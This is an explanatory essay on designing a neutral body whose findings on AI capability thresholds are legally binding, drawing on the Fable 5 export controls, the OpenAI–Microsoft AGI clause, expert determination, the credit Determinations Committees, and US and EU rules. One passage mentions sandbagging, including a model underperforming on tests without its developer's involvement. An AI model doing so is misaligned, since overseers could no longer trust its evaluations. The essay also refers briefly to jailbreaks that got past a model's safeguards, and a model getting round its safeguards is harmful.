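# Designing a neutral body whose findings on AI capabilities are legally binding

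## What a binding finding on AI capabilities is

A binding finding on AI capabilities is a formal decision by an institution, called the determining body, on whether a particular AI system can do a particular thing. The parties must act on the decision whether or not they agree with it. Courts make this kind of decision about other matters every day, such as whether a signature is genuine. Binding findings are of interest for AI because some laws, contracts and proposed treaties contain duties or rights that take effect once a system reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Such rules work only if somebody has the authority to decide that a system has reached the threshold.

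Suppose a law requires a licence for any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer builds copies of such networks and tests its new model on them. The model fails, so the developer concludes that it needs no licence. A government agency repeats the test but gives the model better tools and many more attempts. The model gets in a few times, so the agency concludes that the developer does need a licence. Both sides may be telling the truth. The law did not set how many attempts the model should get or how good its tools should be, so each side made the choices that suited it.

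Something close to this happened in June 2026. On 9 June, the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to keep customers from using its cybersecurity skills for attacks (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a closely related version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no specifics. The company understood it to rest on a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, which it said had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's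 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* carried a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full attacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

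### Four roles

Four jobs must be done before a licensing law affects a developer. First, someone writes the definition, which covers what counts as breaking in, how well defended the network must be, how much help the model may have, and how often it must succeed. Second, someone runs the tests. Third, someone compares the results with the definition and decides whether the model is over the threshold. This decision is the finding itself. Fourth, someone attaches the legal consequence, which here is the need for a licence.

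Problems tend to arise when one party does two of these jobs. A developer that both tests its model and makes the finding can stop testing before the model has shown the most it can do. Getting a model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and money, and a developer hoping for a low result has little reason to put in either. The developer could also deliberately make the model score below its true ability. This is called sandbagging, a term that also covers a model underperforming without its developer's involvement.

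An agency that both writes the definition and makes the finding can decide what "well-defended" means after seeing which networks the model broke into. A developer with influence over the wording can just as easily shift the definition in the other direction. An agency that both makes the finding and picks the consequence is tempted to reason backwards from the consequence it prefers. Officials may see a capability in thin evidence if they want the model off the market, or keep asking for more proof if they fear the economic cost of a halt.

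In the Fable 5 affair, the Commerce Department both made the finding and decided its consequence. It treated the model as a security threat, imposed the licence requirement, and withdrew it eighteen days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the department's letter as stating that "a license is no longer required". An outsider cannot tell from the lifting of a control alone whether officials had got the facts wrong, accepted a repair, or changed their minds about how much risk to run. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Stokel-Walker that the administration had used export controls when its real goal was to block the model for everyone, including Americans. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued that same month as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also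 combines roles, because the director of the National Security Agency helps both to set a threshold for cyber ability and to decide which models meet it. The process is classified, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warned that its opacity undermines public trust.

Legislatures routinely write both the definition of a capability and the legal consequence of finding it, and this usually does little harm. They write both in advance and for all models at once, so they can seldom tailor either one to a result they have already seen. That protection is lost if anyone can change the definition after a result is in.

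### Fact and policy

Anthropic made two different kinds of argument in its statement on the June order. The first was that the ability on display was widely available, for instance in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a claim that tests can settle. The second was that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Tests cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits. The government could have accepted that other models had the same ability and still ordered the recall.

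Stokel-Walker reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed. Attackers can use the same skill to find flaws. So even an undisputed finding that a model is very good at discovering flaws does not settle whether to license it, restrict it or give it to every hospital and bank.

Older industries separate the two kinds of question more clearly. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft system fails, but someone has to choose the failure rate at which a regulator should refuse to let it fly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such limits risk thresholds. In one of their examples, US aviation guidance sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight at one in a billion per flight-hour. In another, British nuclear regulators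 treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They argue that whoever sets a threshold for AI must weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of precautions should count and how to handle uncertainty in all of this. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these decisions.

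They also concede that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They advise using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This suits a determining body well, because accountable officials make the choice about risk when they set the capability threshold, and the body has to decide only whether a model has reached it.

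Careless drafting can undo the separation. If a definition depends on whether a model is "dangerous" or gives attackers "significant" help, whoever makes the finding also makes the policy choice. "Capability threshold" has no settled meaning either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of a model's abilities together with adequate mitigations, but notes that other people mean the abilities alone. The difference mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic was defending a model with its safeguards in place and the government was worried about what the model could do once somebody got past them. Defining the term by abilities alone is safer for a determining body, because calling a safeguard "adequate" is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

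### Why "is this AGI?" is a bad question for a finding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent across the whole range of intellectual work, at about the human level or above. The leading AI companies have each promoted their own version of this seemingly testable capability, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's definition is based on "economically valuable" work, and leaked documents suggest that OpenAI and Microsoft also had one based on $100 billion in profit. In 2025 the two companies agreed to have an expert panel check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

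"Human-level" does not define the idea precisely either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities, and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. A system might beat most adults at most written tasks but lose to a competent plumber or a good trial lawyer at their own work, and the term does not specify how to combine those results into an overall judgment.

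Part of the difficulty is that "AGI" is a term of appraisal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the argument that began in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two camps largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. More test results would not have settled that argument, and far more capable systems had not settled it by late 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) found Australian specialists unpersuaded.

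Parties to a contract can always define AGI themselves, for example as passing a listed set of tests. Whether a system passes is then a question of fact that a determining body can answer. All the judgement is in choosing the tests, and calling the result "AGI" mostly adds a term that the losing side can dispute afterwards.

### From a test score to a finding

A capability evaluation is a structured attempt to get a model to do something. The evaluators choose tasks that represent the capability, such as breaking into a set of mock networks. They connect the model to a harness, the software that feeds it instructions, lets it use tools and keeps track of its work. They set a budget of time, computing power and attempts, then let the model run. A program or a human judge grades what the model has done. The result is a score, typically the share of tasks the model completed.

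Each of those choices can change the score. For example, a model that breaks into a given network on 5 per cent of its attempts has a 5 per cent chance of success if it gets one attempt, but about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who can keep trying cares about the larger number, which is a reason for the definition to specify how many attempts the model gets.

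The harness can matter even more. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a law set its threshold at 80 per cent, the first score would fall below it and the second above. Neither score is wrong, because the standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the other comes closer to showing what this model can do. Only the definition can settle which kind of result the law requires.

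A score may also be a poor guide to the ability behind it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that regulators who rely on benchmarks assume that a model's score is informative about its underlying capability. That assumption weakens when test questions have leaked into the model's training data, when the best models all score near the maximum, or when someone designed the test to produce a convenient result. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because breaking into a network proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have had the wrong tools.

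A finding therefore requires judgment as well as a number. Someone has to decide whether the tasks represent the capability as defined and whether the test conditions match the definition. They also have to allow for error, hear the developer's response to the result, and then give a definite answer.

### Neutral, binding and final

Independence, impartiality and neutrality are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. A body is independent if nobody with a stake in the outcome can instruct its members, withhold its funding or dismiss members for an unwelcome answer. Its members are impartial if they come to a case without having made up their minds. The body is neutral if it gains nothing from either answer. A ministry scientist may be scrupulously impartial but lack independence, because her minister can move her to another post. A testing company with secure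 funding and free of political control would lack neutrality if it earned a fee for each licence that followed from its findings.

A binding finding obliges people to act on it, whereas they may ignore an advisory one. A binding finding is also final if nobody can reopen it except on narrow grounds such as fraud or obvious error. Most trial court judgments are binding but not yet final, because the loser can appeal. A final finding on an AI model would apply to only one version of it under stated conditions, because a later version, or the same version with better tools, may be able to do more.

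Nearly all the public bodies that now test AI models are advisory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that excludes the United States and China, found that eleven jurisdictions had an evaluation body and only the European Union's could act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, among the best known, has no enforcement powers and relies on developers to cooperate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the institute test their latest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

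### Why a neutral body, and the main doubt

The case for a neutral body is that companies have a stake in the findings. A developer facing a licence requirement gains from a finding of low capability. Its rivals may gain from a finding of high capability, and they are often the best equipped to produce the evidence. Amazon, which Fox Business named among the companies that found the Fable 5 workaround, invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it had reasons to favour either finding. A developer can also gain from a finding of high capability if it has a product to sell or a contract that rewards it for reaching AGI.

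It is harder to tell which finding a government would want. A high finding gives officials a reason to take control of a model, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted suspicions that an earlier feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon had influenced the June order, which allies of the administration denied. But the administration had also cut its planned review period for new models from 90 days to 30 because it feared stifling innovation. The Brennan Center could not say who would prevail if government testers and a developer still disagreed after 30 days, and it observed that only Congress could set up an independent authority to test and perhaps license models. OpenAI limited the release of a model that June to customers the administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, as O'Brien (2026) reported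 in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Anthropic said in a statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases if it did so through a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

In late 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 specialists to rate statements about AI thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). This is decent evidence that specialists want outside checks, but not that they want a body with binding powers, since someone can favour verification and still prefer to leave the decision with a regulator.

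The main doubt about such a body is that making its findings binding may destroy the neutrality that justified it. If a finding can halt a product worth billions, or end a country's lead in a military technology, everyone affected has a reason to fight over who sits on the body, what its staff may see and how the definition is worded. Few would bother to capture a panel that only publishes opinions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an advisory body that would judge whether AI companies had given convincing answers about who controls their systems. It could not stop a company from going ahead without an answer, but it would make this visible. The body would also dissolve itself if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, which suggests how much an advisory body depends on the goodwill of the organisations it is meant to judge.

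## Findings made binding by private contract

Companies can make a finding binding between themselves without legislation by agreeing in a contract to accept it. Traders and landowners have long settled the quality of cargoes and the price of land this way. The best-known attempt in AI was a clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies rewrote the clause and then dropped it after nearly seven years, and nobody ever made a finding under it.

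### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced its first deal with Microsoft in July 2019. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI needed money for computing power and offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. Anything it built after reaching AGI would fall outside the licence. In the announcement, OpenAI described an AGI as a system that could master a field to a world expert's level, and master more fields than any one human. The contract instead defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the people now doing them might meet the contract's definition without being a world expert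 in anything. The public could not compare the two definitions until 2026, when the contract became an exhibit in a lawsuit.

OpenAI's own board was responsible for applying the definition. *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes the company's explanation of its governance: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". One party to the contract could therefore decide when the other's rights ended.

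A 2023 agreement reportedly introduced the $100 billion profit test. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the sum was roughly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, and that OpenAI needed only to have systems able to generate it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for its own return. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI could pay it roughly what it hoped to earn. Accountants can check a profit more easily than researchers can check general intelligence, but profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. The reported test also required only the ability to generate the money, so somebody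 would still have had to forecast the profit.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so the board no longer had the final say (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel found, and would include models built after AGI. Other rights still depended on the panel's finding. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, including the exclusive right to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

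On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership was still in place. They wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but did not give the definition or describe the processes.

Two months later the companies changed the deal again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* said that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the panel had also been dropped, six months after the companies announced it. OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era" that September,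 but the phrase no longer affected these payments.

### Who wanted an early finding, and who wanted a late one

Before October 2025, an early finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have let the company withhold its most advanced technology from Microsoft and stop sharing revenue, so a late finding or none would have been better for Microsoft. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

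Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, feared the reverse. His *Complaint* (2024) described how the board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, investors including Microsoft had pressed for his return, and three board members had resigned as one of his conditions for returning. Microsoft then gained an observer's seat. Musk's lawyers argued that the new board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because Microsoft had so much money at stake in its licence. They had an interest in the outcome, since Musk had by then founded a rival AI company, but their argument does not depend on their motives. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and for investment that Microsoft had promised but not yet fully paid. A board could have reasons to make the finding too early or too late, depending on who had more influence over it at the time.

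The panel of October 2025 addressed only Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Under the published terms, it would verify a declaration once OpenAI had made one, but it had nothing to verify if OpenAI never did. Microsoft had no reason to complain if OpenAI made no declaration, and members of the public, whom OpenAI's founders had promised the benefits of AGI, had no way to ask for a ruling.

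The companies never published the panel's membership, test or procedure. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* noted that nobody outside knew who would choose the experts. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Such secrecy makes a panel easy to abolish, because outsiders who do not know what test it would have applied cannot show that the companies abolished it to avoid a particular result.

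There may have been no such result to avoid. A fixed end date and a cap on payments let both companies plan, whereas a dispute over AGI could have tied up billions of dollars for years. Still, it is telling that two well-advised companies chose a fixed date after trying a board, reportedly a profit test, and a panel.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In a complaint filed in February 2024, Musk asked a California state court to determine that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, was AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same determination about Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing. As evidence, his lawyers quoted Microsoft scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

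Musk took the case to federal court a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts. In the new complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he asked the judge to declare the whole licence void. If she held it valid, he asked her to declare that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI.

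No court decided the point. Musk was not a party to the licence, so he had to rely on promises he said OpenAI's founders had made to him. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that his emails with them did not amount to an express contract, but she let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims*, 2025). At trial a year later, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

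By then the companies had removed the clause that would have given an answer its main commercial effect. An outsider who wants a court to rule on somebody else's contract may spend years establishing the right to bring the case, and the parties can change the contract in the meantime.

### Expert determination

Expert determination is a well-tested way to settle a technical question under a commercial contract. A named expert answers the question, and the contract requires the two parties to accept the answer. Companies use it to value shares when one partner buys out another, to work out the final price of a business after a sale, and to check whether a cargo meets its specification.

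The clause usually names the expert, or a person such as the president of a professional institute who will choose one if the parties cannot agree. It then states the question, sets a deadline, specifies what evidence the expert may demand, and sometimes prescribes a method. Finally, the parties agree that the expert "acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator", and that the decision is final and binding unless there is fraud or manifest error.

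The phrase about arbitrators distinguishes expert determination from arbitration, which is a private form of trial. An arbitrator hears both sides and can settle a whole legal dispute, while an expert normally answers only a narrow question, can investigate alone, and need not hold a hearing unless the contract requires one. Expert determination is therefore quicker and cheaper, but if one party disobeys the result, the other may have to sue for breach of contract to enforce it.

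When parties have agreed to accept a particular expert's opinion, courts seldom reopen it, because substituting another would give them something they had not agreed to. In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a tenant was giving up a flat and the landlord had to pay a price set by an agreed surveyor. The surveyor set it at £10,000. The landlord then obtained two other valuations, of £3,500 and £1,250, but the English Court of Appeal held the landlord to the £10,000. The court said that an honest valuation was binding even if it was wrong, and that a landlord who thought the surveyor careless could sue the surveyor.

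Fraud is the clearest exception. If the expert colluded with one side, the other side did not get the honest opinion it had agreed to accept. The exception for obvious error, which contracts usually call manifest error, is narrow. It covers blunders such as a misplaced decimal point, but rarely a mistake that takes days of argument to demonstrate.

An expert's decision also fails to bind if the expert answered the wrong question or ignored the instructions. The same court applied this rule strictly in *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* in 2001. A contract for the sale of gasoil named a laboratory method for measuring its density, but the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The court held that the result did not bind the parties because they had agreed to accept a measurement made by the named method.

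Suppose a contract names a set of tests and a particular harness for an AI model, but the expert uses a better harness that brings out more of what the model can do. Under the reasoning in *Veba*, the losing side could escape the finding even if it was sound. Leaving the choice of harness to the expert would make the finding harder to attack, but the parties would know less about what they were agreeing to. A sensible clause would fix the capability and the success rate, and expressly let the expert choose the parts of the method that go out of date quickly. The parties would still need to choose a capability that an expert can measure.

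OpenAI and Microsoft may have written their panel into a clause of this kind. It would have protected a finding from challenge by a party that disliked it, but would not have helped once both parties preferred to have no finding.

### The credit Determinations Committees

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, set up regional Determinations Committees whose findings have bound the credit default swap market since 2009. A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults or another listed "credit event" occurs. The committees decide whether a credit event has occurred for almost all standard contracts. Billions of dollars can depend on whether they count a government's deal with its lenders as one.

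Each committee has fifteen voting seats, ten for the banks that deal in the contracts and five for investors such as hedge funds and asset managers. Any party to a relevant contract can submit a question. A finding that a credit event has occurred needs 80 per cent of the votes, or twelve of the fifteen, so the ten banks cannot make one unless at least two investors join them. If neither answer gets twelve votes, the question goes to three outside reviewers, typically senior lawyers. If the committee was closely divided, two of the three can settle it. If at least 60 per cent of the committee favoured one answer, all three must agree to overturn it. The committees publish how each member voted.

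In March 2012 the committee for Europe ruled twice on Greece, which was negotiating to cut its debts. The contracts covered a restructuring only if it bound all holders of a bond. The European Central Bank had exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones that would escape the losses, and Greece had reached an understanding with representatives of its private lenders. On 1 March the committee voted 15–0 that neither step was a credit event, because nothing had yet forced a loss on all the bondholders. The ruling angered some investors, who suspected that the banks were protecting themselves or helping European governments avoid embarrassment.

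On 9 March Greece used a new law to impose the exchange on bondholders who had refused it. The committee met again that day and voted 15–0 that a credit event had occurred. The contracts covered about $3.2 billion of debt, excluding those that cancelled each other out. An auction ten days later valued the bonds at 21.5 per cent of their face value, so sellers owed the remaining 78.5 per cent, or about $2.5 billion.

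The committee applied the same wording to different facts, and both rulings are easy to defend. The contracts worked less well. Greece had replaced most of the old bonds by the time of the auction, so the payout depended on the price of the new ones, which happened to be low enough to compensate buyers properly. ISDA revised the standard terms in 2014, partly so that future payouts would not depend on such luck.

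The market accepts judges who hold positions in the contracts they rule on, even though the rules do not require members to stand aside when they would gain from one of the answers. One reason is that a large bank usually has contracts on both sides. A bank that has bought protection from one firm and sold the same protection to another may have little at stake in whether a default has occurred. But it could lose heavily if one contract paid out and the other did not, which could easily happen if different courts heard the two disputes. A quick answer that applies to everybody therefore matters more to such a bank than its preferred answer. Members also expect to be buyers in some future cases and sellers in others, so a dishonest reading that helps them now may hurt them later. The supermajority requirement, the published votes and the outside reviewers limit what a few members with large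 one-sided positions could do.

Few of these protections would carry over to a committee of AI developers. If a finding of high capability triggers a licence requirement, the developer loses and has no other contract that gains from the finding. Rival developers might welcome a burden on a competitor, but they would know that the same reading would soon apply to their own models, so they could all come to prefer a lenient one. The sums are also larger. The Greek payout was about $2.5 billion across the whole market, while Microsoft's stake in OpenAI alone was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. Two unanimous votes on fairly clear wording are weak evidence that judges with a financial interest would decide fairly with that much at stake.

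### Keeping a panel alive when both parties want it gone

Because thousands of contracts rely on the committees, no two firms can abolish them, and this advantage would carry over. Two firms can agree to settle their own contract differently, but everyone else's contracts stay the same. When ISDA wants to change existing contracts, it asks firms to sign up, and firms that do not sign keep the old terms. Only two parties had to agree to create the AGI panel, so the same two could agree to end it.

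A contract can make such a clause harder to remove by giving an outsider a right that depends on the finding. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft had promised a named public university a free licence to any system that the panel verified as AGI. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, once the university had told the company making the promise that it accepted, the two companies generally could not have cancelled the right without the university's consent, unless the contract allowed it. American courts follow a broadly similar rule. The outsider has to be an identifiable person or organisation, and OpenAI's promise to benefit "all of humanity" gave no particular person a clear right to object when the clause was removed.

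The right would also have to include the power to put the question to the panel, and the panel would need a right to test the models. If a university could collect its licence only after OpenAI had declared AGI, then the university, like the public, could do nothing if OpenAI never made that declaration.

Public officials can hold the veto instead. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Nolan reports that California's attorney general won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets before agreeing not to oppose it. Officials with that leverage could require companies to keep a panel as a condition of approval, so that the companies would need their consent to remove it.

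Whoever holds the veto will sometimes use it badly. An outsider can refuse a sensible update to an obsolete test, or demand money for agreeing to one. It may also be too close to the companies to refuse anything. Even the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, seemingly the natural guardian of a clause about AGI, could profit from giving the clause up because it owns part of OpenAI's business.

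## Governments that already classify AI models by capability

The United States and the European Union both single out the most capable AI models for closer attention. The American category depends on a secret test of hacking ability, while the European one depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train the model. The head of an intelligence agency makes the finding in the United States, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes it in the European Union, so neither government has given the decision to an independent body. A developer cannot remove either arrangement by renegotiating a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with theirs, but the governments can still change the rules.

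### The classified American benchmark

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security, then changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking skills in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a group of agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no other definition of that term, so the public doesn't know what puts a model in the category.

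After describing the benchmark and the threshold, the order requires the NSA's director to make "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. Tech Policy Press takes it to mean deciding whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. The federation objects that no experts outside the government are in a position to catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres to do the assessments but would leave the final decision with the agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency even though a civilian one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was available.

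A designation has few formal consequences. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users that the developer and the government select together. This first outside release may come well before the public one. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises requiring a licence or any other permission to release a model.

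A developer has few ways to object. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a developer cannot refuse the label, even though it can refuse to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted him as saying that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer could try to sue under the general law on agency decisions. But American courts usually review a decision under that law only if it has legal consequences, so a designation may be harder to challenge because the scheme is voluntary.

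The agencies finished the framework on time, or nearly so. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come in to discuss it the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to Britain, whose AI Security Institute was then struggling to get access to new American models.

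Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Nothing in the order's wording supports that description, so the case for it depends on how the administration has behaved. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power to impose export controls on Fable 5. Any developer thinking of opting out of the voluntary framework would remember those controls. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

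The administration describes its policy differently. The order's opening section credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it presents the framework as collaboration with industry to protect the country's computer systems. Early access fits this account, because it gives the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. Keeping the benchmark secret is also reasonable, since developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen and hostile states learn nothing from it.

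Both accounts could be true. The order may not require developers to get a license, but they may still feel unable to release a model without the government's approval. While the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company cooperates out of fear or because it wants the help.

### The European presumption

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, applies to "general-purpose" models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* quotes the Act as defining these models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks. The Act imposes extra duties on models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds what the most advanced models have been recorded doing. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a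 model that equalled the best in 2024 could be far behind two years later without having changed.

Applying such a standard directly would require a new comparison of the leading models every few months. To avoid this, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The amount of computation is a rough proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on a test.

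The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, does not pose systemic risks despite crossing the threshold. The Commission then accepts or rejects these arguments. If the evidence is inconclusive, the presumption that the model poses systemic risks stands. This is sensible, because a low test score may only reflect a weak test. Under the American order, by contrast, a model has no special status until an official designates it.

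The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but also its number of registered users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Regulators have reason to watch a widely used model, even a mediocre one, because its failure might cause serious trouble. But a designation based on popularity would not be a finding on capability in the sense that matters here, because popularity is not evidence of what a model can do.

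A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or designate it as having systemic risk. Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel, the European panel can raise a case that neither the developer nor the Commission wanted to open, but it cannot make the Commission decide the case.

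Developers of models in the higher category must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can run its own tests or appoint outside experts to run them. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as passed applied these duties to new models from August 2025 and gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned postponing separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not change the 10²⁵ presumption.

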